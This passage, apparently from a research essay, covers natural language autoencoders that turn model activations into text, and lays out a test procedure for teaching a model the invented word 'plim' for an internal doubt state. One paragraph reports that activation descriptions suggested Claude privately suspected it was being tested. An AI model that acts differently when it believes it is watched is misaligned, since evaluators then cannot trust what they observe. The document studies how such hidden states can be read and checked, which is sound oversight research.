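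Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a similar objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a telephone number can identify a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

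A stronger test is to change the description and see what the original model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and injected the difference into the model. This worked about half the time, and in those cases the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". If the two copies had swapped the meanings of "rabbit" and "mouse", the model's line would have contradicted the edited description.

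Even this kind of test can leave several translations possible. Descriptions of Claude's internal states sometimes suggested that it suspected it was being tested when it had not said so, and they suggested this less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same drop would occur if the underlying state merely responded to artificial-looking prompts.

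Later researchers have looked for checks that do not depend on reconstruction. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) swaps the activation and checks whether the proposed concept changes with it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages and tests whether the descriptions reveal a writer's native language when the model does not state it. The researchers can check the answers against records about the writers, but nobody has such records for a model's doubts.

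### A procedure for one invented word

The following procedure combines steps from these studies. It is meant to give an invented word, "plim", a meaning that does not start from human descriptions of doubt.

1. Find the state. Ask a model many factual questions several times each, and pair questions it usually gets wrong with questions it usually gets right. Match each pair for topic, length and how much people tend to hedge. Then subtract the average activations for the right answers from those for the wrong ones. The result is the "plim" direction.
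2. Build near neighbours. Make other directions from long questions, from questions on which people hedge, and from descriptions of doubtful people. Adjust their strengths, and those of some random directions, until they all disturb the model's output equally.
3. Teach the word. Using the same text in every condition, train the model to answer "plim" when the "plim" direction is present and "not plim" when there is no injection or a different one. Leave out one neighbour and some tasks for later.
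4. Write down the predictions, including how often each answer should occur, before running any tests.
5. Run the tests below.

The best first step is to train only the new word's embedding, as in the work on neologisms. If that is enough, the rest of the network already had a route from the state to a report. If only an adapter works, training may have created that route.

| Test | Prediction | What a failure would show |
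|---|---|---|
| the same injection on new tasks | "plim" | the model learned the training tasks, not the state |
| sham runs | "not plim" | the model says "plim" out of habit |
| text written under injection, with the injection removed | "plim" no more often than in sham runs | the model infers the state from its own words |
| the omitted neighbour and new random directions | "not plim" | the word means something broader, such as "disturbed" |
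| the same injection while the model judges whether the writer of a neutral passage is plim | "not plim" | the injection makes the word likely whatever the subject |
| new questions the model usually gets wrong, without injection | "plim" | the word names the injection, not a state that occurs naturally |
| the same questions with the direction subtracted | "not plim" | the word depends on the question, or on another state that goes with it |

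The number of trials also matters, because even 120 sham runs without a false report, as in Ferrara's study, are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 2.5 per cent. If the model fails the first test, a probe can help explain why. If the probe can still read the state just before the answer, the information is present but the model does not use it; otherwise, the injection may have faded too soon.

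A model that passed every test might still use "plim" to mean either "in this state" or "likely to be wrong". To find out which, the researcher could keep injecting the direction while showing the model proof that its answer was correct. The model should then withdraw the word "plim" if it means "likely to be wrong", but keep using it if it names the state, much as people can still feel unsure about a sum they have just checked.

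The researcher could then teach a second word, for another state, to both this model and a copy that had never learned "plim". If learning the first word helped, this model would need fewer examples than the copy. Ferrara's transfer results suggest it would help very little, at least after training on only a few states.

Finally, the researcher could ask the model in English whether it is unsure, without mentioning "plim", while adding or subtracting the same direction. If this changed its answers, the model's use of "unsure" would depend at least partly on a state that accompanies its errors. If its answers varied only with how much people hedge on the topic, the model would probably be imitating human caution.
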